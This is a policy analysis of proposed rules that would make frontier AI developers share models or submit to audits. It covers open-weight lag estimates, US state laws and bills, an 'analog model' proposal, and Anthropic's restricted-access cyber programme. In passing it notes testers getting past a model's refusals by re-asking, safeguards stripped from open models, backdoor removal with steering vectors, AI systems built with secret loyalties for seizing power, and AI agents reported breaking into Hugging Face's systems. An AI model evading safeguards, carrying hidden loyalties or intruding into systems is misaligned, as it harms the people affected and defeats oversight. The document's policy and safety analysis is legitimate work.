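# Rules that would make frontier AI developers share capabilities or run checks few others can afford

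## What the two kinds of rule ask of developers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually one that works with text and computer code, whose abilities are at or near the highest yet reached. Few companies build such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do so in the United States, and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are some months behind. Since 2023, governments have been considering special rules for these developers, and two kinds have led to disagreement about who benefits. A duty to share would require a frontier developer to give others access to a model, the model itself, or the methods and data used to build it. A duty to check requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in its models, or to let outsiders do so.

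### Training, running and testing a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns one string of text into another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington research centre, describes as numbers that scale the signals between the network's artificial neurons. The developer sets the weights by training the network on a vast body of text, measuring how badly it predicts each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer refines the model further with graded tasks and examples of the behaviour it wants.

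All this takes large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many, but labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

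Running a finished model costs far less than training it, but the cost recurs with every request and grows with the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, gives examples in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the developers' advertised rates, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

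Those runs were evaluations, in which testers give a model a task and score what it does. One of AISI's evaluations, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. The testers start the model at the edge of the network and average the number of steps it completes over ten runs.

### Served access and possession of the weights

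Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access through a website or programming interface. Customers with this served access send text and get text back. The developer can monitor requests, block those a filter marks as dangerous, ban a customer, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's servers and train it further. AISI lists several advantages: no data goes back to the model's maker, the user pays only for computing, and no supplier can change or retire a model that a product depends on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But the developer permanently loses its controls over the model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, though a later holder can often undo that training with little effort. When DeepSeek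 V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again, without undoing any training.

If a government orders a developer to release a model's weights, nobody can reverse the release. If the government instead orders the developer to offer access through a service it controls, the government can later reverse the order, and the developer can cut off a customer who abuses the model in the meantime.

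### An example of each duty

American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a shield from competition law that would let them cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a sharing rule tied to that request. Companies that used the safe harbor would have to publish the weights of capable models on a timetable that outsiders could plan around, after each model passed an independent evaluation of its risks. A company could decline the safe harbor and keep its weights, which a flat duty to share would not allow.

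Illinois has enacted a law that will require annual compliance audits by independent parties from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the country's new safety requirements by the lawyer Tam.

People argue about the two duties together because both affect the gap between a few leading developers and everyone else. Compulsory release would narrow it by giving followers something they could not yet build. Audits may widen it, because an audit takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of OpenAI's, and some tests may require a stronger model than the small company has. Lawmakers can reduce that effect by exempting smaller firms, which leaves some models unchecked, or by paying for the tests, which puts the cost on the public.

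The case for each duty also depends on how long the gap between leaders and followers lasts. If followers reach today's frontier unaided within a few months, compulsory sharing saves them little time. A short gap also weakens a checking rule that covers only the leaders, since other companies' models will soon have the same dangerous abilities. AISI treats the gap as time to prepare, when defenders who can use the best closed models might fix weaknesses before similar attack tools circulate without safeguards.

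### How far open-weight models trail

The most careful general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

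For each day *t*, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest day *s* on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag on that day is *t* − *s*, and the headline figure is the average over the whole period. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch tested significance by resampling the test results many times and recalculating the index for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous standard, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher.

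Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Epoch scores it at 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. The leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the comparison omits them. The estimate is also only a rough guide to competition, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than leaders with followers. For instance, Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

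AISI's estimate covers only attacks on computer systems. AISI pairs each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those for specialists with ten years' experience, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 matched the best closed models of February. On "The Last Ones", a network test, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the finding does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

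Those jumps show that a few months can bring a lot of progress, which helps explain why other testers describe the same models less favorably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American test put Moonshot's later Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

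Measurements from the autumn differ on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is growing. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a less favorable picture of the same model, citing its score of 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as American chip controls tighten and closed developers block distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

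The two readings can both be right. When a new closed model jumps ahead, the gap in points widens at once, while the lag in days grows gradually until trailing models match it. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind. Based on the measurements so far, three to seven months is a fair range, with cyber ability toward the upper end.

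### Law, bill, pledge and demand

Reports on AI policy often fail to distinguish between laws, bills, voluntary pledges and demands, which differ greatly in force. A law binds the companies it covers, although its duties may start years after it passes. A bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it, and its contents can change before then. A company can usually drop a voluntary pledge without legal penalty. A demand is what somebody wants from a government, and it has no legal force however detailed its text is.

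AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three American states that have enacted frontier AI laws. According to Tam, California's act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. California's act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any critical incident. Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS judges that the European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

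Legislators often weaken checking duties before they become law. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to their bill in July 2025 and then deleted it, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement.

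Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws. The main House bill on checks is the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its chief parts are incident reports, independent audits, continuing safety assessments, and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

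Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23. That version would have barred states from adding their own obligations on audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

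The pledges include the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which 20 companies signed, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The agreements under which five American developers let CAISI test models before release are also voluntary.

Demands come from the industry as well as from its critics. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for compulsory testing and independent assessment. Anthropic went further and wrote a bill that would require registered outside evaluators to review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft, so it is still a demand, although it is written as a bill. The companies also want different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier,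 Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. Anthropic favoured an agency that could block a release, Google preferred that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejected review before release.

The duty to share has advanced much less than the duty to check. The Manhattan Institute's bargain is a think tank's proposal, and no enacted frontier AI law appears to require a developer to share its model with a rival. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the state laws and the safety chapter of the European code of practice. All nine require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. Nearly all also require developers to protect their weights from unauthorised access, which is in tension with sharing them. The accounts by AEI and Tam mention no duty to supply competitors either. These are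 analysts' summaries and they leave out China, so they could omit a minor access clause, though a general duty to supply rivals would be hard to miss.

Competition law, which applies to every industry, might still force a developer to give access in a particular case. The most direct US federal order on access to frontier models in 2026 restricted it. This export control directive, issued on June 12, blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

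## What developers could be required to share, and why

A duty to share could cover served access to a model, its weights, or several other things that a developer owns or knows. Users can lose served access. After the export order of June 12, Anthropic had to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research. Some weeks later, more than 100 American institutions had Mythos back, the blogger thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, and anyone who downloaded its weights still has them.

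### From test reports to training methods

The table runs from the least revealing disclosure to the most revealing.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient gains | What the developer loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and threat reports | Knowledge of what a model can do and how attackers use it | Some secrecy, sometimes reputation | No, though the facts go stale |
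| Safety methods | Safeguards and tests for its own models | A lead in safety work; attackers may study the safeguards | No |
| Served access | Use of the model, without sight of its workings | Its choice of customers, and some protection from distillation | Yes, except for what customers have already copied from the outputs |
| A smaller related model | Weights it can inspect, alter and run cheaply | Some sales, and clues to how it builds models | No |
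| An older model's weights | A full-size model that is behind the frontier | The remaining income from that model | No |
| Current weights | The model that the developer sells today | Its main product and all control over use | No |
| Training methods | The ability to build successors, given enough chips | Its lasting advantage over rivals | No |

Anthropic's draft bill would require a public report on each new model, according to Baker Botts. Threat reports can be more technical and include the signatures of known attacks and the measures that stop them. Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could exchange such data with little antitrust risk.

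Safety methods include training that makes a model refuse some requests, filters that scan what customers type, and procedures for testing both. A rival that copies these methods makes its models safer but not much more capable, so the developer that shares them gives up little. Legal caution still holds companies back. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes a collaboration that covered only models already released to the public, and says that sharing unreleased models or proprietary safety research may face more antitrust uncertainty.

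The burden of a duty to provide served access depends on its terms. A developer that had to serve anyone who paid could no longer turn away a rival, but if it had to serve only approved researchers, most of its business would carry on as before. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended in 2024 that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models.

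Training methods come last because they can be used to build the next model, while weights provide only the current one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers disclose the weights, the training code, and information about the training data. A developer could also publish its methods but keep its weights, though a company without large numbers of chips could then do little with the methods.

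Supporters of sharing have four aims: to let outsiders examine models, to increase competition, to equip defenders, and to stop a small group from holding decisive capabilities alone. These aims call for different disclosures.

### Outside scrutiny and the analog-model proposal

Researchers who can only query a model can see what it answers. They usually need the weights to find out why it answers that way, or whether it has a hidden behaviour that ordinary questions don't trigger. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists independent researchers' ability to study and stress-test the system directly among the main benefits of open weights.

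Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to give researchers weights without releasing those of the commercial model. Any laboratory that released a frontier model would also have to release an "analog", a small model of the same or a similar architecture, trained on the same data toward the same objectives and finished by distillation from the large model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so a model with one trillion parameters would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion. The range is wide to hide the large model's size. Someone who sees a 20-billion-parameter analog can infer only that the large model has between 400 billion and 4 trillion.

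After deploying the large model, the laboratory would have one to three months to release the analog. During that time it would add safeguards and check whether the analog made it easier to misuse the large model or extract its abilities. It would then publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, with a description of the architecture and training data, and scripts or documentation that let others reproduce the work. Releases would be voluntary or subsidised in the first year and compulsory from the second. Regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to comply, suspend its future releases or publicise the failure, and national AI safety institutes could audit its compliance reports.

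The proposed legal basis for enforcing the analog rule in the United States is the Export Control Reform Act. That basis is doubtful because export controls let a government stop a transfer, while the rule requires the power to compel one. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Publication also weakens export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after release only at the right chokepoints.

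#### Whether findings carry over to the large model

The proposal helps oversight only if findings about the analog also hold for its parent. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity. Adding one while the model runs makes some behaviour more or less likely.

Oozeer and colleagues studied a model with 0.5 billion parameters that contained a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. They found a vector that almost eliminated the behaviour, then used a small neural network to translate it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the rate with vectors made for those models. Lee and colleagues moved seven steering directions from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion,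 and reproduced the effects of directions found in the larger model. The two experiments used less than $80 of computing time.

These results are real, but the models were too close in size. The largest jump was eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, while the proposal needs findings to hold across a jump of 20 to 200 times. None of the small models would have met the proposal's size cap, since each had at least 12.5% as many parameters as the larger model it was paired with.

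The paper also cites evidence from models further apart in size. Lee and colleagues found that models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters arrange their representations of words in very similar ways. That makes transfer more plausible, but nobody tested a safety fix across that size range. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite work by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a small model's answers to train GPT-4, and report that this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance. Burns and colleagues claimed only close to GPT-3.5-level performance on language tasks. Their experiment tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, so it did not show that a flaw in a small model will also turn up in a large one.

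Another practical obstacle is that translating a steering vector requires internal data from both models. Outsiders would have only the analog, so they would have to give each finding to the laboratory and rely on it to run the test. The proposal also acknowledges that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage. Oozeer, who led the backdoor experiment, is also an author of the proposal, so independent replication would be especially useful.

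The paper's claims about how closely an analog would match the large model are also in tension. The paper argues that small models are faithful stand-ins because distillation and related techniques can compress very large models with less than 2% loss of capability. But it also tries to reassure developers and security officials that an analog would lack the large model's full performance and could not replace it commercially. An analog that lost under 2% would be a serious competitor to the large model and nearly as dangerous. A much larger loss would make the analog safer to publish but give researchers less reason to trust it as a proxy.

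#### What an analog would cost

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759: $70,053 for training, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training, and $1,813 for three years of hosting. They put this at about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, or 0.2% if the total is doubled to allow for staff.

That looks too low for the rule as they wrote it. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so an analog with 0.5% to 5% of its parent's parameters, trained on the same data, needs about 0.5% to 5% of the computation. The authors acknowledge this relationship and reply that the analog can share infrastructure with the main run. Sharing saves money on preparing data and building software, but not on the chips' running time. On the $93 million training run their percentage implies,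 the analog would cost about $465,000 to $4.65 million.

A frontier developer could afford that. The more awkward consequence is that a "small" analog at the top of the permitted range could be a substantial product. Five percent of the computing that Epoch AI speculatively attributes to GPT-5 is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

In response to the worry about lost sales, the authors say that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid service after releasing its Llama models. But Llama was Meta's main line of models, so the case does not show what happens when a company that depends on selling a closed model must give away a small copy. The case is better evidence for the research benefit, because the authors count more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used Llama derivatives. On this evidence, the analog rule would be a fairly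 cheap way to support safety research, but it is unproven as a way to oversee the models that matter most.

### Competition and the Manhattan Institute's trade

To compete with a frontier developer, a company needs a model good enough to sell. Once a model's weights are public, any firm with servers can sell access to it, and competition among these firms pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute wants American models to spread this way because Chinese ones already do. In the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, against 36.5% for American ones. American companies release weights too, but so irregularly that businesses cannot plan around the next release. They keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

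The institute's safe-harbor bargain, the work of Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, has five steps:

1. Congress creates an antitrust safe harbor for cooperation on safety and against theft and distillation.
2. Each developer decides whether to claim it.
3. A developer that claims it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
4. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each model due for release.
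5. The developer publishes the weights of a model that passes.

According to the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* newsletter, the obligation falls on "labs claiming the safe harbor", so the release is a condition of receiving a benefit, as when a government gives a grant only to companies that publish their results. The analog rule, by contrast, would bind every frontier laboratory, whether or not it wanted anything from the government.

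Developers will accept a sharing condition on the antitrust safe harbor only if they value the safe harbor enough. Congress had not yet created it when Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to do so in September. Developers might also decide that they can manage without it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has suggested that existing law already accommodates cooperation on safety, and Mondaq's briefing reports that the department is considering new guidance. But in practice, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, company lawyers find the law too unclear to let their researchers approach counterparts at rival firms. If that is right, the safe harbor has some value to developers today, but clear guidance would make it less valuable and leave them little reason to share weights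 in exchange for it.

#### The narrow zone

The institute accepts that its releases must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It argues that a zone exists where all three conditions hold, "even if it is narrow".

If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months, a year-old American model would already be behind them on the day its weights were released. To beat them, a model would have to be less than about seven months old, and perhaps less than three. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight months apart, so a flagship that young might still be the one its developer was selling. Because the commitment is to release "versions" of models, a developer could avoid this problem by building a smaller model for the purpose. That model would have to be good enough to win customers from Kimi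 or Qwen without taking too many from the developer's own paid service.

A developer that wants the safe harbor but would rather keep its weights private would benefit from failing the evaluation, because failure excuses it from releasing them. The evaluator would therefore need to be truly independent, and the rule would need to specify what a developer must share instead if its model fails, such as a weaker model.

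The methods for such tests are also immature. Users can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open model within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press, so evaluators have to test the model without them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) drew up four practices suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four, and most met none. American releases would compete with Chinese open-weight models, but the White House told American companies in August that its voluntary testing framework would not cover those models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

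Even a successful schedule would open only part of the market. Venzke (2024) warns in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that concentration in other parts of the market can cancel out the competition that public weights create. A new company hosting a model still needs chips and data centres, and a few companies own most of these.

### Defence and concentrated power

The argument for sharing capabilities for defence is that people who protect computer systems need tools as good as those attackers use. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that more than 20 companies joined, makes this one of its main arguments. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers,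 as the Manhattan Institute recounts.

The episode shows that a safeguard can shut out a defender during an emergency, but not that the defender needed public weights. A verified account with looser safeguards would also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, and a developer can limit such accounts to vetted defenders.

The fourth aim is to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a state by force has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, so a very small group might need hardly anyone else's cooperation. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace government and military staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could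 build secret loyalties into systems that others later use. Or a few senior people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to increase their power.

Their recommendations on sharing mainly address exclusive access. They want developers to share information about what their models can do, the specifications for how the models should behave, and how the developer uses its computing power. They also want developers to share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. This is a much narrower demand than publishing model weights for everyone. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

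Served access helps only partly, because the developer can switch it off. That weakness matters especially here, since the people who control the developer may be the group the rule is meant to restrain. A government can also order a shutdown, as events in June showed. A legislature or court would be more secure with a copy of the weights on its own protected machines and enough chips to run the model, although every extra copy gives thieves another target. Sharing doesn't protect against secret loyalties, because every recipient would get the same compromised model. The paper recommends audits to address that danger.

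Sharing is more urgent when leading developers are further ahead of the rest. As long as followers catch up within months, no group holds a decisive capability for long, though a developer's unreleased models may be further ahead. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a short lead could grow. The argument for sharing is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and it supports sharing information now more clearly than handing over model weights.

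### Misuse, theft, distillation and investment

The misuse objection applies most strongly to model weights, especially those of current models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and even the companies behind the open letter concede the loss of control. Amodei objects specifically to dangerous models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Access to a model on the developer's servers carries less risk, though some remains because filters sometimes fail. Test reports carry a risk only if they describe an attack in enough detail for someone to use it.

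Critics of the misuse objection say it overstates how much a model helps an attacker. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon also needs materials, equipment, laboratory access and practical skill, and that closed models can supply much of the same text. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that others can intervene later, since banks can block payments, software suppliers can fix flaws, and vendors can control dangerous ingredients. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* favors spending political effort on preemptive action only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. Its author thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this test but criminal hacking does not.

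The point about materials is persuasive for biological and chemical weapons but much less so for hacking, where working code may be all an attacker needs. All three replies also defend a developer's freedom to publish, whereas a duty to share would remove its freedom to withhold, even when its own tests had alarmed it. Such a duty therefore needs a stronger case, and the loss of that freedom is the best reason to make any compulsory release of weights depend on an independent evaluation.

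Theft matters most when a rule makes developers share model weights with a few recipients, because each recipient is another place the weights can leak from. Published weights don't need to be stolen, and access through a developer's servers keeps the weights in one place. MIRI (2024), a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, cites leaks of weights from Meta's first LLaMA model and from the French developer Mistral. Meta had first shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral with an early customer. A rule that gave weights to rivals or government bodies in confidence should therefore allow for the chance that they leak to the public.

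Distillation is mainly a problem for served access, since a copier needs only a model's answers. Amodei says that it takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports a sponsor's complaint that the practice rewards stealing over innovation. The companies in the open letter distinguish unlawful copying from distillation in general. According to a summary by CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, they argue that every major laboratory uses distillation.

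Frontier developers already sell served access, so they face this risk even without a duty to share. Such a duty could change whether they can refuse or ban a suspected copier. A rule that made a developer serve its rivals would need to let the developer limit the volume of their requests and forbid them from training on the answers. The analog rule raises the problem in another way, because the developer would do the distillation itself and publish the result.

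The concern that mandatory sharing would discourage investment applies mainly to current weights and training methods, which earn the money that pays for the next model. Sharing test reports and safety methods would barely affect this income, and old models earn little of it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects a broader version of the objection, which it attributes to the policy writer Dean Ball. It argues that he cannot claim both that the frontier stays steep and valuable and that open weights will wipe out the investment needed to reach it. This is a good answer to complaints about competitors' open models, but not to a developer forced to share its own newest model, because competitors would then get the frontier itself.

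### One model under each form of sharing

Suppose that on January 1 a developer finishes a model that is better than any other at finding software flaws. In its first week, the model finds 300 unknown flaws in widely used programs and writes working attacks for 30 of them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's figure that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that lag holds, attackers would have an equally good tool, without safeguards, between early May and early August.

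If the law requires developers to share only test results and threat reports, the developer publishes a summary and sends the details of each flaw to the program's maintainers. The maintainers can repair the 300 flaws reported to them, but neither they nor other readers of the summary can look for more.

A duty to share safety methods would give other developers the filter that distinguishes requests to test one's own code from requests to break into someone else's. Sharing it would not make any program safer immediately, but other closed models would have a good filter in place by the time they reach the same ability.

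With served access, a company that writes hospital software can run the model on its own code and find flaws that the AI developer never looked for. A criminal using a false company name can try the same thing on a bank's software. The developer may notice the pattern and close the account, but the criminal keeps any attacks the model has already written.

The developer would release the analog, which would have 5 to 50 billion parameters, by the start of April. Researchers could study what happens inside it when it recognises a flaw, and might find a way to suppress its writing of attacks, which the developer would then have to try on the large model. The safety of the release depends on how much of the large model's ability to find flaws survives distillation. An analog that can find 10 of the 300 flaws is mostly a research tool, but one that can find 250 is an attack tool that runs on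 modest hardware.

A few months' difference in age greatly changes how useful an older model is to customers and attackers. In January, the best open-weight models would be about as good as the frontier models of the previous June to September, so weights from the previous May would help attackers very little and few customers would want them. Weights from October would be one to four months ahead of anything people could already download, so both customers and attackers would want them.

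If the developer has to publish its current weights, everyone gets the model on January 1, and defenders lose their four to seven months. Any software company can then use the model to search its own code for flaws without asking permission, but attackers can use it to look for a way in. Thezvi calls it "the bad scenario" when both sides have the same model, and ranks only one case as worse, when the attacker has the better model. A defender must find and fix every flaw and get users to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone hasn't patched.

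Training methods don't give anyone a working tool in January, and a criminal without a data centre can't use them. But a rival with enough chips can use them to train a comparable model, improve on it and publish the weights well before May, and the original developer would have no say in whether it did.

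## Access to restricted models for those who must defend against them

A developer that withholds a model from general release because the model is too good at finding software flaws must still decide who may use it, and those users can fix their software first. Anthropic faced that decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have since fixed both.

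A small access program can protect many people if it admits the right maintainers. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and when its developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from it. But a fix to Linux doesn't repair the software a bank wrote for itself, or help a hospital examine its own records after a break-in.

### How Anthropic chose its defenders

Project Glasswing began on April 7 with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

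Anthropic funded the first stage with up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each if divided evenly among the first 50 or so organisations. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those rates, a scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 2 million costs $2,750 before any discount. Anthropic also gave open-source security groups $4 million in cash.

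On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Some foreign bodies therefore had access, but without a list outsiders cannot tell which governments and banks did not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now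 cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place.

The 100-million-person test makes sense for a scarce tool, but it excludes a town's water company no matter how badly that company needs help. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing admitted about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of them.

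The labour needed to fix flaws was also scarce. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part. CyberScoop reported that defenders had used Claude Security, a code-scanning product running on the publicly available Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders could therefore still do a lot without Mythos, and would have gained little from it if they lacked engineers to write and install fixes.

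In August Anthropic began offering results from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to customers who could not use the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have the model scan code they own. They get a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an attack. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

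### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

From October 6, six months after Glasswing began, ordinary security teams could apply to use a Mythos model directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, with weaker filters at each higher tier. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier.

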